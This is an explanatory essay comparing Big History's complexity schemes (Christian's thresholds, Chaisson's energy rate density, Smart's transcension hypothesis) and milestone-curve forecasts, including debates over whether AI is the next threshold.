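# Big History thresholds, energy rate density and the transcension hypothesis

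## What the three schemes claim and the ideas they rest on

Big History is the study and teaching of the past as one account, from the Big Bang about 13.8 billion years ago to the present. It combines cosmology, geology and biology with the history of human societies. In most versions, the early universe was hot and nearly uniform, and since then stars, planets, cells, brains and cities have appeared, each more intricate than what came before. Some writers extend the account to artificial intelligence.

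The three best-known schemes come from the historian David Christian, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson and the futurist John Smart. They overlap heavily but disagree about what drives the rise in complexity, whether anyone can predict it, and the place of AI. Smart names AI as part of the sequence, Chaisson treats computers as one more kind of machine, and Christian's candidate for the next great step is something other than AI.

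### The three authors

Christian began as a historian of Russia and taught his first Big History course in 1989, at Macquarie University in Sydney. In *The Trajectory of Human History*, he complains that most of his colleagues study slices of the human past and neglect the largest scales. He claims that the universe has grown more complex in steps, which he calls thresholds, and that each step came when the right ingredients met the right conditions. He identifies eight, and in *The Ninth Threshold* he proposes a ninth, a "conscious planet" on which billions of people pool what they know and decide together what happens to the Earth. He illustrates it with greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons. His book *Future Stories* does discuss AI, but as one topic among several, alongside human evolution and interstellar travel, according to Macquarie University's *How do we prepare for an uncertain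 future* (2023). Nothing in the scheme requires him to emphasize a conscious planet over AI. Bohan also writes about the ninth step in *Threshold 9*, and lists the rise of AI among the things a roadmap for the next hundred years must take seriously.

Chaisson, of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, prefers the name "cosmic evolution" and finds Big History a little provincial because it follows only the line of events that led to us. Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, argues that flows of energy build and maintain every ordered thing, and that a system's energy rate density, the energy passing through each gram of it each second, tracks how complex it is. Energy rate density rises from galaxies through stars, plants and animals to brains and machines. He places engines, jet aircraft and computers on the same continuum as living things and sees no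 basic difference between them. He writes that "evolution is not a predictive science" and expects more complexity but no particular outcome.

Smart is president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a small nonprofit. He has been interested in accelerating change since at least 1999, when he started a website called SingularityWatch, according to Edge's *John Smart*. He holds that the universe both evolves, branching unpredictably, and develops, as an embryo does, along a course that is predictable in principle. He sees intelligence as part of that predictable development. He expects advanced civilisations to retreat into ever denser and smaller computing instead of spreading among the stars, an idea he named in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). In an essay on resilience, Smart (2026) lists the networks that life has added in layers: self-replicating chemistry, complex cells, many-celled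 bodies, nervous systems, human culture and technology, and now self-improving AI. He thinks the list "should be a source of comfort, not fear".

The three schemes differ most over prediction. Chaisson holds that chance and necessity work together in every change, in proportions nobody knows. Smart holds that some features of the far future are as settled as adulthood is for a healthy child. Christian is hopeful about his conscious planet but says that there are "no guarantees". So even if all of Chaisson's measurements are right, they do not establish Smart's conclusion, which also requires the idea that the universe develops, an idea Chaisson does not supply.

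Hesketh (2023), in *A History of Big History*, compares the field with earlier attempts to unite human and natural history, among them universal history and the "evolutionary epic". According to the University of Queensland's *A History of Big History* (2024), a notice of the book, he argues that Big History favours necessity at the expense of contingency, which makes past events look inevitable. This criticism applies much more strongly to Smart, who explicitly claims necessity, than to Chaisson.

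### Entropy, free energy and open systems

All three schemes have to reconcile growing order with the second law of thermodynamics, which seems to forbid it. The human body is one example of such order. Chaisson estimates that the average adult eats about 2,800 kilocalories a day, which is roughly 130 watts, or 130 joules per second. The brain uses about 20 of those watts. Nearly all of the energy leaves the body as heat, through the skin, breath and sweat. The body gives off as much energy as it takes in, so strictly speaking the person hasn't used up any energy.

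The person has used up free energy, which is energy that can still do work because there is some difference to exploit. Food and oxygen hold a chemical difference: they can react to form carbon dioxide and water, and the body uses that reaction to move muscles and build proteins. The heat leaving the skin carries nearly the same number of joules, but the only difference left is between a body at 37°C and a room at, say, 20°C. Even a perfect engine working between those two temperatures (310 and 293 on the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero) could turn only 1 − 293/310 of the heat into work, or about 5.5%, which is 7 joules out of every 130. Once the heat has spread evenly through the room, none of it can do work.

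Entropy measures how far this evening-out has gone. Ludwig Boltzmann defined it as S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside, ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant. Energy scattered among the molecules of a room can be arranged in vastly more ways than energy stored in a sandwich. The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system, one that neither matter nor energy enters or leaves, does not fall, apart from chance dips far too small to matter here. The law rules out a person living off the warmth of a room, chilling the air and building muscle with the heat, even though this would conserve energy.

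But the person at the table is an open system, with food and air coming in and heat and waste going out. The law applies to the person and the surroundings taken together:

ΔS(person) + ΔS(surroundings) ≥ 0

The first term can be negative if the second is large enough. When heat Q flows into something at temperature T, it raises the entropy there by Q/T, so 130 joules a second entering a room at 293 kelvin add about 0.44 joules per kelvin every second. That is enough to offset the drop in the body's entropy from a lot of repair and growth. Physicists call this exporting disorder. It stops once the body runs out of both food and reserves.

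The second law of thermodynamics allows local order to grow as long as total entropy does not fall. Christian overstates the conflict when he tells students that the laws of physics imply the universe should be getting less complex, yet it has become more so, though this is an engaging way to open a lesson. Chaisson is more exact. He describes islands of order in seas of growing disorder, and says that no structure in nature, including life, violates the law.

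As Chaisson himself remarks, thermodynamics specifies what can happen but not what must. A lunch burned in a stove gives off about as much heat and raises the entropy of the room about as much as one that a person eats, but burning it builds nothing. A flow of free energy is therefore necessary for order but not sufficient, and the claim that order tends to increase over billions of years needs separate evidence.

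### The trouble with "complexity"

All three schemes say that complexity is rising, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Physicists can measure entropy, but low entropy is not a good proxy for complexity. A perfect crystal has very low entropy and a gas has high entropy, yet both are monotonous. Chaisson defines complexity as "intricacy, complication, variety, or involvement among the interconnected parts of a system", but this definition doesn't specify how to measure it.

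Biologists have tried to measure complexity by counting things such as the size of the genome, the number of cell types and the ecological relations a species belongs to, but the counts disagree. In the figures Chaisson collected in 2014, a human has about 3.2 billion base pairs (the letters of DNA), a pufferfish roughly 365 million and a lungfish 133 billion, which would make the lungfish some forty times as complex as the human. A human has around 22,300 genes, a scorpion 33,000 and an apple 57,000, so by gene count the apple is the most complex of the three. Chaisson's own measure puts people above plants but below birds in flight, a result he accepts.

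Chaisson concludes that genomes are "faulty markers of species complexity", and most people would agree. But they can tell that the apple's score is wrong only because they already have a ranking in mind. He reasons similarly at the start of his argument, where he rejects total energy as the measure because a star has far more of it than a flower, and any living thing is "surely" more complicated than any lifeless one. If measures are rejected because their rankings seem odd, the remaining measure's agreement with intuition is weak evidence for it. It is still some evidence, because a measure chosen this way can surprise its author. Chaisson once wrote that our galaxy was as complex as the life of a tide pool or a tropical forest. He now calls that a subjective impression, and ranks galaxies below virtually all living things and probably below most stars. It is hard to say whether the new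 ranking is more accurate than the old one without an independent way to judge how complex a galaxy is.

Christian's thresholds require no arithmetic, but they have the same problem. Spier (2022) points out in *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History* that far more than eight transitions increased complexity, including the capture of sunlight by living cells, the arrival of life on land and the taming of fire. Without a measure, or at least a rule, it is unclear why some transitions count as thresholds and others do not.

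### The technological singularity and the Fermi paradox

Smart's scheme also relies on two ideas from outside Big History. The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow or predict. The argument is that a machine good at designing machines would build a better designer, which would then finish the next one sooner. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Mathematicians would call the end of those four years a singularity. If every round takes two years, growth is steady and there is no such date. Real machines would reach some limit long before infinity, so the outcome depends on whether the rounds get shorter, and for how long.

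Smart uses the term a little differently. In *The transcension hypothesis* it refers to the emergence of "postbiological" intelligence and life forms, which succeed living things and no longer depend on biology. In his 2026 essay Smart goes further, arguing that AI has already crossed the threshold of recursive self-improvement. He cites OpenAI's February 2026 statement that a version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had debugged its own training and contributed heavily to its own design. This is evidence that a model helped the people who make it, but it does not show that AI can keep improving itself without them or that each round of improvement is shorter than the last.

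The Fermi paradox is that nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations, although there has been ample time for one to spread across the galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and, on Chaisson's dating, roughly 12 billion years old. A probe moving at 1% of the speed of light would cross it in 10 million years. Even if stops along the way made the trip ten times as long, it would take less than 1% of the galaxy's age. Perhaps intelligent life is extremely rare, or dies young, or stays at home, or leaves traces that astronomers do not recognise. Smart proposes that civilisations turn inward and fall silent. The silence fits all of these explanations, so by itself it is not evidence for any one over the others. Christian raises the same puzzle in passing, noting that planets like the Earth seem to be very common and that no one has direct evidence of another conscious one,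 but he leaves it open.

### Three questions about evidence

A scheme that covers all of history has many facts to choose from, and people can easily mistake a good arrangement of known facts for a discovery about them. Three questions help to tell the two apart.

1. Is the quantity or event defined before the data are chosen?
2. Does the claim forbid any observation?
3. Has anyone checked it against data that its author did not use to build it?

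The first guards against choosing examples to suit the pattern. Spier reports that when he raised this with supporters of the thresholds, they usually conceded that the choice was arbitrary but said it worked well in teaching. That is a good reason to use the thresholds in a syllabus, but it gives little support to anyone who wants to extend the series to a ninth threshold and learn something about the future.

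The second law of thermodynamics, which stops a person from living on the warmth of the air, is a strong claim because one clear counterexample would disprove it. Part of Smart's scheme is similar. He writes in *The transcension hypothesis* that if transcension is a universal rule, the early radio leakage of every civilisation should stop "without exception" as it matures. A single old civilisation that was still leaking would count against him. Chaisson claims a general upward trend in energy rate density and allows for outliers, so his claim can be shown false only if somebody says beforehand how many exceptions it allows.

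The third question is the hardest to satisfy, because there is only one known history of life and all three authors knew how it went before they began. New data can still come from other planets, from machines built after the author wrote, or from systems whose complexity someone else has assessed by other means. On transcension, the Acceleration Studies Foundation says it believes the data already show an "inner space" future. Smart has been more guarded about related parts of his scheme. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) calls postbiological life inevitable on Earth-like planets and expects it to be more ethical than biological life could ever be, but concedes that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

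## How Big History divides the past into thresholds and what it puts ninth

Christian's scheme is the easiest of the three to state. It consists of eight events, and he explains each in the same way. Existing ingredients combine when conditions are just right, which he calls Goldilocks conditions, and the combination has a property that none of the ingredients had. For example, hydrogen and oxygen are both gases at room temperature, but a spark joins them into water, which is a liquid.

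Spier, who taught Big History at the University of Amsterdam, first published the idea of Goldilocks conditions in 2005. He used it to explain how complexity declines as well as rises. Christian credits him with the idea but applies it mostly to how complexity rises.

The table lists the eight thresholds with the usual explanations. The dates for the last three come from Voros's *Profiling ‘Threshold 9’*. Solis and LePoire date the origin of life to about 3.7 billion years ago in *Review and Analysis of Big History Periodization Approaches*, and Christian rounds it to 4 billion.

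| | Threshold | Date | Ingredients | Goldilocks conditions | New property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Big Bang | 13.8 billion years ago | Unknown | Unknown | Space, time, matter and energy |
| 2 | First stars | More than 13 billion years ago | Hydrogen, helium, gravity | Slightly denser patches of gas that can collapse | Lasting local sources of heat and light |
| 3 | New chemical elements | From the first stars until now | Hydrogen and helium nuclei | Very hot, dense stellar cores | Rich chemistry |
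| 4 | Sun, Earth and solar system | About 4.5 billion years ago | Gas and dust containing heavier elements | A disc of material around a young star | Rocky planets |
| 5 | Life on Earth | 3.7 to 4 billion years ago | Carbon compounds | Liquid water and a moderate flow of energy | Metabolism and reproduction |
| 6 | *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 to 300,000 years ago | Social primates with large brains | Long evolution towards precise language | Collective learning |
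| 7 | Agriculture | 10,000 to 11,000 years ago | Foragers, plants and animals fit for taming | A warmer climate and less free land | Dense, settled populations |
| 8 | The modern revolution | 200 to 300 years ago | Global trade, science, fossil fuels | Fast exchange of goods and ideas | Industrial societies able to alter the planet |

The first row has two blanks because, as Spier points out, nobody knows what conditions allowed the Big Bang, or whether that question even makes sense. In the other rows, early thresholds supply the ingredients for later ones. Life, for example, needs carbon, nearly all of which was made in stars. That dependence is well established and doesn't rely on the idea of thresholds.

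### A threshold with numbers

Spier accepts that one entry, the making of heavy elements in stars, deserves to be called a threshold. It fits well with one dictionary sense of the word, a level above which something happens and below which it doesn't.

A few minutes after the Big Bang, nearly all ordinary matter was hydrogen and helium. To make carbon or oxygen, atomic nuclei have to come close enough to fuse, but their positive charges repel each other. The repulsion grows with the product of the two charges, which is 1 for a pair of hydrogen nuclei, 4 for helium and 36 for carbon. Heavier nuclei have to collide faster to fuse, so the gas has to be hotter. Hydrogen fuses at roughly 10 million degrees. Helium needs about 100 million, carbon more than 500 million, and silicon, the last fuel, around 3 billion.

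Making carbon takes high density as well as heat. When two helium nuclei fuse, they form beryllium-8, which falls apart in about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a second. Carbon forms only if a third helium nucleus arrives before then. In a given volume, the rate of these triple collisions is proportional to the cube of the density, so gas half as dense makes carbon at an eighth of the rate. The early universe was hot enough, but by the time it contained helium it was far too thin to make more than a trace of carbon. The core of an old star is dense enough, with each cubic centimetre of helium weighing ten kilograms or more.

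Gravity supplies both the heat and the pressure. The centre of the Sun is at about 15 million degrees and 250 billion times the pressure of air at sea level, which is enough to fuse hydrogen but not helium. When a star's core runs out of hydrogen, it shrinks under the weight above it and heats up. How hot it gets depends mainly on the star's mass. Stars with less than about half the mass of the Sun never get hot enough to fuse helium. The Sun will eventually fuse helium into carbon and oxygen and then stop. Stars with more than about eight times the Sun's mass go on to make elements as heavy as iron, where fusion no longer releases energy, and their cores collapse. Many of them explode and scatter the elements they have made. Most elements heavier than iron form when nuclei absorb neutrons, in ageing giant stars and in violent events such as collisions between neutron stars.

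The new property is chemistry. Helium bonds with almost nothing and hydrogen usually forms one bond, but a carbon atom can bond with four neighbours. These bonds let carbon form chains and rings, which living things largely consist of.

The discovery of technetium in stars also supported this account. Technetium is a metal with no stable form, and even its longest-lived kinds lose half their atoms in about four million years. In 1952 an astronomer detected it in the light of giant stars much older than that. Any technetium present when the stars formed would have decayed, so they must have made it themselves.

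The other thresholds lack numbers like these. Spier says scholars only partly understand what caused life, humans and agriculture to appear, and that chance probably mattered a good deal. Of the three, agriculture offers the best evidence about causes. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that a warmer climate was one of the conditions. Life has only one known origin, so it is much harder to tell a necessary condition from an accident.

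### Collective learning

The sixth threshold matters most to Christian's view of the future. He argues that humans are the first species on Earth able to learn collectively, meaning that they share information and build up a huge store of it over generations. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, and different groups crack nuts in different ways, but their knowledge does not accumulate as ours does.

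A calculation with invented figures shows why this could be a threshold in the strict sense. Suppose that in each generation a community forgets 5% of what it knows and adds new knowledge equal to 4%. Its knowledge shrinks by 1% a generation, and after 500 generations, or about 12,500 years, less than 1% of it is left. If the community adds 6% instead, its knowledge grows by 1% a generation and ends up about 145 times as large. A slight improvement in language could therefore be enough for a species to start accumulating knowledge instead of losing it. Nobody has measured the real rates for early humans or for the apes they evolved from.

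Historians can estimate population. There were perhaps seven million people at the end of the last ice age, 900 million in 1800 and nearly eight billion in 2020. The population therefore grew by an average of about 0.05% a year before 1800 and 1% a year since. Collective learning would produce this kind of acceleration, since inventions such as writing and the telegraph help people share further inventions. But coal and oil also contributed, and historians can't separate the two effects using population figures.

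Spier is unimpressed by the term because he thinks it means essentially what the anthropologist Edward Tylor meant by "culture" in the nineteenth century. He also proposes studying "collective forgetting" alongside it. He has a point about forgetting, because its rate matters exactly as much as the rate of discovery in the calculation above.

Voros argues that someone who looked only at energy would hardly notice the sixth threshold, because early humans got their energy from food, as other animals do. He suggests that the way humans processed, stored and passed on information set them apart. The list therefore mixes thresholds marked by energy with at least one marked by information.

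### How the list changed

According to Spier, Christian's first book on the subject, *Maps of Time* (2004), has no thresholds. They appeared in a later audio course, which Spier dates to early 2008. Its publisher advertised eight points at which "something truly new appeared". Bill Gates listened to the course and later funded the Big History Project, a free online course for secondary schools. Christian launched the project in a TED talk in March 2011, where he presented the eight thresholds in the table.

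The list in *Origin Story* (2018) differs slightly. Its eighth threshold is now the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which humans dominate change on Earth, starting in the twentieth century. The book's timeline instead calls the eighth threshold the fossil fuel revolution, which began much earlier. Solis and LePoire note that the timeline also marks the seventh threshold with the end of the last ice age. In terms of the recipe, the end of the ice age is a condition for agriculture, not a new kind of thing. The sequence also includes a ninth threshold for the first time, a sustainable world order, with a question mark.

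These changes are small, but it is hard to find a reason in the recipe for choosing the Anthropocene over the industrial revolution as the eighth threshold. Geologists had rules for making a similar choice. They mark the boundaries of epochs by changes in layers of rock, and in 2024 their international body rejected the Anthropocene as a formal epoch. Christian has no comparable procedure for rejecting a candidate.

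### The conscious planet

In his essay for schools, Christian applies the recipe to a future conscious planet. The ingredients are a planet with life so vigorous that one species has gained the power to change the planet's course deliberately. The Goldilocks conditions are that members of this species can work together across the world and pool their knowledge. The new property is conscious control of some of the largest changes on Earth. He compares this to lifting an arm, which a person decides to do without thinking about the millions of cells involved. Similarly, people would make the big decisions while tides and mountain-building carried on by themselves.

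He says that the planet may be managed "for the good—or ill—of future generations", so the conscious planet differs from the sustainable world order in *Origin Story*. Humanity could create a conscious planet and then wreck it, which a sustainable order rules out by definition. An observer in 2100 who saw runaway warming under a world government could say that the prediction of a conscious planet had come true but the prediction of a sustainable order had failed.

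Christian is hopeful because he sees people as great learners who increasingly collaborate across borders and have a good record of working together on common goals. He acknowledges the world's many conflicts. He gives no date and no measure of how conscious a planet has to be, so his confidence that things will turn out well is best read as a personal judgement.

AI has a modest place in this picture. In *Preparing for the future*, a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in November 2023, Christian again treated it as one topic among several. Elsewhere he sketches three long-range futures for humanity: collapse, a stable world under a conscious planet, and a later spread beyond Earth. He doubts that the stable phase would last more than a millennium or two, because people will start to redesign themselves. Their successors might be much like us, "very clever machines", or a mixture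 of the two. In this account, intelligent machines could end the history of our species, but after the conscious planet has emerged.

### Other candidates for number nine

Voros, a physicist turned futurist, picks his ninth threshold by a more explicit method. He takes the eighth threshold to be the move to fossil fuels and defines the ninth as the time when they are no longer the main source of energy for human societies. He reasons that this time must come because fossil fuels are finite, so he doesn't need to settle when oil production will peak. He then imagines himself at that later date and looks back to ask how people got there.

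Voros then sorts the possible routes using a scheme from the futurist James Dator, who found that images of the future fall into four classes. In the first, growth continues. In the second, society collapses. In the third, society becomes disciplined, either by organising itself around an overriding value or, in Voros's version, because energy is scarce. The fourth is transformation through new technology or a change in human consciousness, and Voros places the technological singularity in this class as a hybrid of the two kinds.

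Voros thinks continued growth is very unlikely without a technical breakthrough, because it depends on abundant energy. He thinks the most probable future is a slow decline over many lifetimes into an energy-poor disciplined society. He also draws an analogy with the seventh threshold, when foragers who ran out of new land had to settle and farm. People who now search for oil and move on may similarly have to become "energy farmers". If so, people might move towards places with good sun, wind or underground heat, and countries rich in geothermal energy might form a cartel as oil exporters did.

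Voros's method is clearer than Christian's, but two things weaken the forecast. Solar power has become far cheaper since Voros was writing in the early 2010s, which makes a move away from fossil fuels without a long decline more plausible. Also, Christian's eight thresholds are all increases in complexity, but Voros defines the ninth in a way that could leave the world less complex, so he no longer applies Christian's condition for counting something as a threshold.

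Lars Tvede, who writes books on business cycles and technology, is one of the few writers who put AI next. In *What'll be humans' role in next complexity cascade*, Tvede (2025) counts "complexity cascades", critical points at which simple elements combine into structures with new properties. His model case is again the forging of elements in stars. He argues that dense concentrations of information in data centres are now giving rise to intelligence that can work without people, which he counts as the eleventh cascade. He expects AI systems that set their own goals within a few years, and machines that match or exceed the whole human workforce within 25 years.

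Tvede's comparison with stars fails at the most important step because he doesn't say how much information, at what density, has to come together before it makes an independent mind. Physicists can say how hot and dense helium has to be before it makes carbon. Without a similar threshold for information, a reader can't check whether the point has passed or is still far off. Tvede also concludes that the rise of AI is not a threat because it continues a cosmic story, but that story includes destructive events such as exploding stars.

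OER Project's *Complexity & the Future*, a lesson from the course that grew out of Gates's funding, includes the prompt "Could AI be the next threshold?" Students then choose their own ninth threshold and work out its ingredients and Goldilocks conditions. The exercise implies that a class can do this for several different answers.

### Spier's case against thresholds

Spier wants Big History to abandon thresholds altogether and recommends the approach in his own book, which describes transitions without numbering them. He therefore has a stake in the argument, but he had raised his objections privately since January 2011, before the TED talk, and most of them are easy to check.

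Spier's main complaint is that Christian has no criteria for what counts as a threshold. He also asks why plate tectonics, complex cells, stone tools, the first states and the voyages of Columbus are missing. Christian did call the rise of states a "mini threshold", but gave no rule for what makes a threshold mini. Spier suggests that the present spread of networked computers might qualify too. Anyone who proposes AI as the ninth threshold would have to explain why the ninth was not the computer itself.

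He also objects that the list narrows in scope. Stars and heavy elements appeared all over the universe, but the fourth threshold concerns one solar system, the fifth one planet, and the last three one species on that planet. If a more complex kind of thing arose elsewhere ten billion years ago, it wouldn't be on the list, because nobody on Earth would know of it.

The thresholds also cover shorter and shorter spans of time. Spier starts human history seven million years ago, about 0.05% of the time since the Big Bang, and says that four of the eight thresholds fall within it. Only three on his own list do: humans, agriculture and modernity. The correction hardly helps Christian, because those three fall within the last 300,000 years, or about 0.002% of the total.

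Finally, Spier says that the thresholds mark only increases in complexity. Human activity has been simplifying the living world for some 12,000 years, and the Sun will burn out, but neither is counted as a threshold. He suspects that thresholds are of little use for the far future because they are tied so closely to human history.

### The defence and the search for a rule

Christian, like other supporters, defends thresholds as a teaching device. When Solis, a retired physician, and LePoire, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, asked him, he confirmed that he had divided his lectures and textbook this way only for teaching. The school course partly supports this. In *An Introduction to Big History*, Bain offers students a second version, from the geologist Walter Alvarez, with four movements: the cosmos, the Earth, life and humanity. In that version, AI would be part of the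 fourth movement rather than the start of a new one. But Christian also tells students that the past gives "lots of hints about likely futures", and he uses the thresholds to look for them.

Solis and LePoire defend dividing the past into periods while accepting much of Spier's criticism. They say that people remember long material better in chunks, and that a period name conveys a lot of information in a word or two. They see nothing wrong with focusing on Earth and humans, since we know little about other planets and can't ask other species for their views. Spier accepts this focus in his own book, which also narrows to the Earth once it reaches life, though he tells his readers that it is narrowing.

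Their reply on decline is weaker. They point out that after an asteroid impact killed about 75% of species 66 million years ago, the number of species recovered within three to five million years. That is a brief setback in the history of life, but it is at least ten times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, so the recovery offers little reassurance about a human civilisation.

Solis and LePoire agree with Spier that the lack of criteria is a real problem, and they find it in other schemes too. Chaisson names seven epochs without explaining how he chose them. Robert Aunger, who studies the evolution of behaviour, did better in 2007 with 16 periods, each beginning with a lasting new kind of system that draws on a new source of energy. But any rule has drawbacks. Choosing thresholds by novelty in energy use may leave out the first many-celled organisms and the first grammatical language,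 while choosing them by information or organisation makes the control of fire and even farming look minor. Solis and LePoire would have an international working group choose the thresholds and keep the list up to date, as geologists do with theirs.

In *Synthesizing Historical Research Leads to a Simple, Compatible, and Extensible Big History*, LePoire adds that a good framework should be simple, fit what other disciplines have found and yield some testable hypotheses. He warns that a consistent interpretation of events does not exclude other interpretations.

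The strictest rule comes from the psychologist Gregg Henriques and the biologist Tyler Volk, writing in the Journal of Big History in 2023. They call the eight thresholds "mostly educational anchor points". In their scheme, a major new realm begins only when a new kind of evolution does, with its own way of copying things, varying them and keeping some of the variants. Life qualifies through genes, animal minds qualify because animals try out behaviour and retain what works, and human culture qualifies because people pass on ideas. Stars and planets don't qualify because they are large collections of things and nothing in them is copied. This rule removes some of Christian's thresholds and adds the animal mind.

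### Running the recipe on three futures

AI easily fits Christian's recipe. The ingredients are computer chips, electricity and the stored writing of billions of people, which is a product of collective learning. The conditions are cheap computing and companies willing to pay for vast amounts of it. The new property is that machines can solve problems without being given the solutions.

A sustainable world order also fits the recipe, with scientific knowledge and governments as ingredients, worldwide communication as the condition, and economies that stay within the planet's limits as the new property. The recipe gives no reason to choose one candidate over the other, and it allows both to happen, in either order.

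Collapse seems not to qualify as the ninth threshold on Christian's list, because a threshold has to lead to something more complex. That exclusion is only a matter of definition and doesn't make a nuclear war any less likely. The definition is also hard to apply to a slower decline. Voros describes the stages that the writer John Michael Greer expects after the age of oil, including a period of "salvage", when people take old buildings and machines apart for materials, and later an "ecotechnic" society based on renewable resources and organic farming. Each stage has ingredients, favourable conditions and a new way of life. Without a measure of complexity, it would be difficult to prove that the ecotechnic society was simpler than the one before it and therefore didn't qualify as the ninth threshold.

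The recipe works for heavy elements because physicists can state the conditions in advance and then find stars that do and don't meet them. Nobody has stated such conditions for AI, but the rule that Henriques and Volk propose at least suggests what to look for. They mention that technology already evolves outside the human body and leave its status open to debate. Under their rule, AI would begin a new realm if AI systems copied themselves with variations and the successful variants spread without anyone choosing them. For the most part, people still decide which models to train, copy and retire, which would make AI part of human culture for now.

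## How lists of milestones become forecasts

Christian gives no date for his ninth threshold, but several other writers use lists much like his to date the next great step. They call the events on these lists milestones, and their rules for choosing them are no firmer than his.

An author first collects the events that seem to matter most, dates each one and measures the gap between it and the next. The rate of milestones is one divided by the gap, so a gap of 50 years means 0.02 milestones a year. The author then fits a curve to these rates and extends it into the future.

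The gaps between milestones shrink toward the present on nearly all of these lists. Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting consultancy in Switzerland, compiled one of the best-known lists. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) puts six billion years between the Milky Way and the origin of life, six thousand between agriculture and writing, and 45 between the transistor and the Internet. People disagree about which curve the gaps follow, and about whether they shrink because history speeds up or because of how people make lists.

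### The hyperbola

One candidate is a hyperbola:

y = C/(t* − t)

Here y is the rate in milestones per year, t is the date, and C and t* are constants adjusted to fit the list. As t approaches t*, the rate grows without limit. If C is 2, milestones come once a century when t* is 200 years away, once a decade when it is 20 years away and once a year when it is two years away. An exponential curve has no such date, because it keeps doubling at fixed intervals.

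The formula also means that each gap is the same share, 1/C, of the time left before t*. When C is 2, each gap is half the remaining time. The ever-shorter rounds of machine design in the argument for a technological singularity follow the same pattern.

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, presented a calculation of this kind in 2003. His list runs from the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He found that each phase was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before, which would shrink the phases to nothing in 2004. Panov (2005) also extends the pattern backwards in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*. The first phase on his list lasted 2.5 billion years, so the phase before it should have lasted about 6.7 billion. He estimates that the chemistry that led to life took 5 to 7 billion years. The Earth was only about half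 a billion years old when life appeared, so most of that chemistry would have had to happen elsewhere in the galaxy. Good evidence that life's chemistry began on Earth would count against this bold extrapolation.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made milestone plots famous in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plots how long ago each event happened against the time to the next event, on two logarithmic axes, where each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down to the present. Kurzweil calls this exponential growth and puts the singularity in 2045. Korotayev objects in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025) that an exponential curve has no singularity and that Kurzweil drew a hyperbola without noticing.

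Andrey Korotayev, of HSE University in Moscow, then fitted the formula to both lists. For Modis's milestones, which Kurzweil had used in one of his plots, he got C = 2.05 and t* = 2029. For Panov's, he got C = 1.89 and t* = 2027, which differs from Panov's own date because their methods differed. In both cases the curve accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the rates.

Korotayev takes the date of 2027 or 2029 as a sign that the old pattern is about to end and that change will slow down, not become infinitely fast. He supports this with the history of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population had followed a hyperbola for nearly two thousand years, with t* on Friday 13 November 2026. In Korotayev's version, the population in millions is 215,000/(2027 − t). That gives 3.8 billion for 1970, which is close to the true figure, but 31 billion for 2020,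 when the actual figure was just under eight billion. Growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s, half a century before t*. Korotayev argues that milestones have also started to fall away from their curve.

Akop Nazaretyan took the extrapolation literally. In *Mega-History and the 21st century singularity puzzle*, he expects a crucial turning point for the planet near the middle of this century. Korotayev replies that the calculations Nazaretyan relied on do not give that date, since Panov's gave 2004. But Korotayev's own forecast of a slowdown doesn't come from the fit either, because the formula doesn't include one. His evidence for it has to come from population and economic growth.

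### Modis's bell curve

Modis also expects a slowdown, and he builds it into the curve. For his 2002 study he gathered 302 dates from 13 lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and one of his own, and grouped them into 28 milestones. To turn the gaps into a measure of complexity, he defined the importance of a milestone as

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

He had kept only the greatest milestones, so he then assumed that they were all equally important. Under this assumption, the complexity that a milestone adds, in arbitrary units, is one divided by the time until the next milestone.

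Modis fitted two curves to these values, with milestone number instead of year on the horizontal axis. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before. The next gaps between milestones would then be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and so on, and all future milestones would arrive by about 2026. Plotted against calendar years, this curve is the hyperbola again, since gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total.

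The other curve comes from logistic growth, as when rabbits on an island multiply quickly at first and then level off as food runs short. The number added each year rises to a peak and then falls, forming a bell curve. This curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. It peaked around 1990 and put the next milestone 38 years ahead. Modis printed the date as 2038 but later counted from the Internet milestone in 1995, which gives 2033. He also argued from the curve's symmetry that the universe has roughly another 15 billion years to run, whereas astronomers expect the smallest stars to keep shining for trillions of years.

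Twenty years later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis checked the two curves against events. He notes that the exponential required milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. This is a fair test in principle, but the result depends on who decides what counts as a milestone. A defender of the exponential could cite the smartphone, which became popular after 2007, and the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

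### AI as milestone 14

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the exercise for human history alone, starting with the control of fire 700,000 years ago. He reused Sagan's list, one from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and one that he had compiled with a colleague, and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two of them, along with two other scientists, each suggested one or two additions. The result was 128 events, which he grouped into 14 milestones. The most recent six are these:

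| | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next, in years | Complexity added (1/gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Renaissance, printing press | 542 | 311 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 231 | 127 | 0.0079 |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 104 | 55 | 0.0182 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 49 | 44 | 0.0227 |
| 13 | Internet, human genome | 5 | 28 | 0.0357 |
| 14 | AI, big data, social media | −23 (2023) | Unknown | 0.0350, from the curve |

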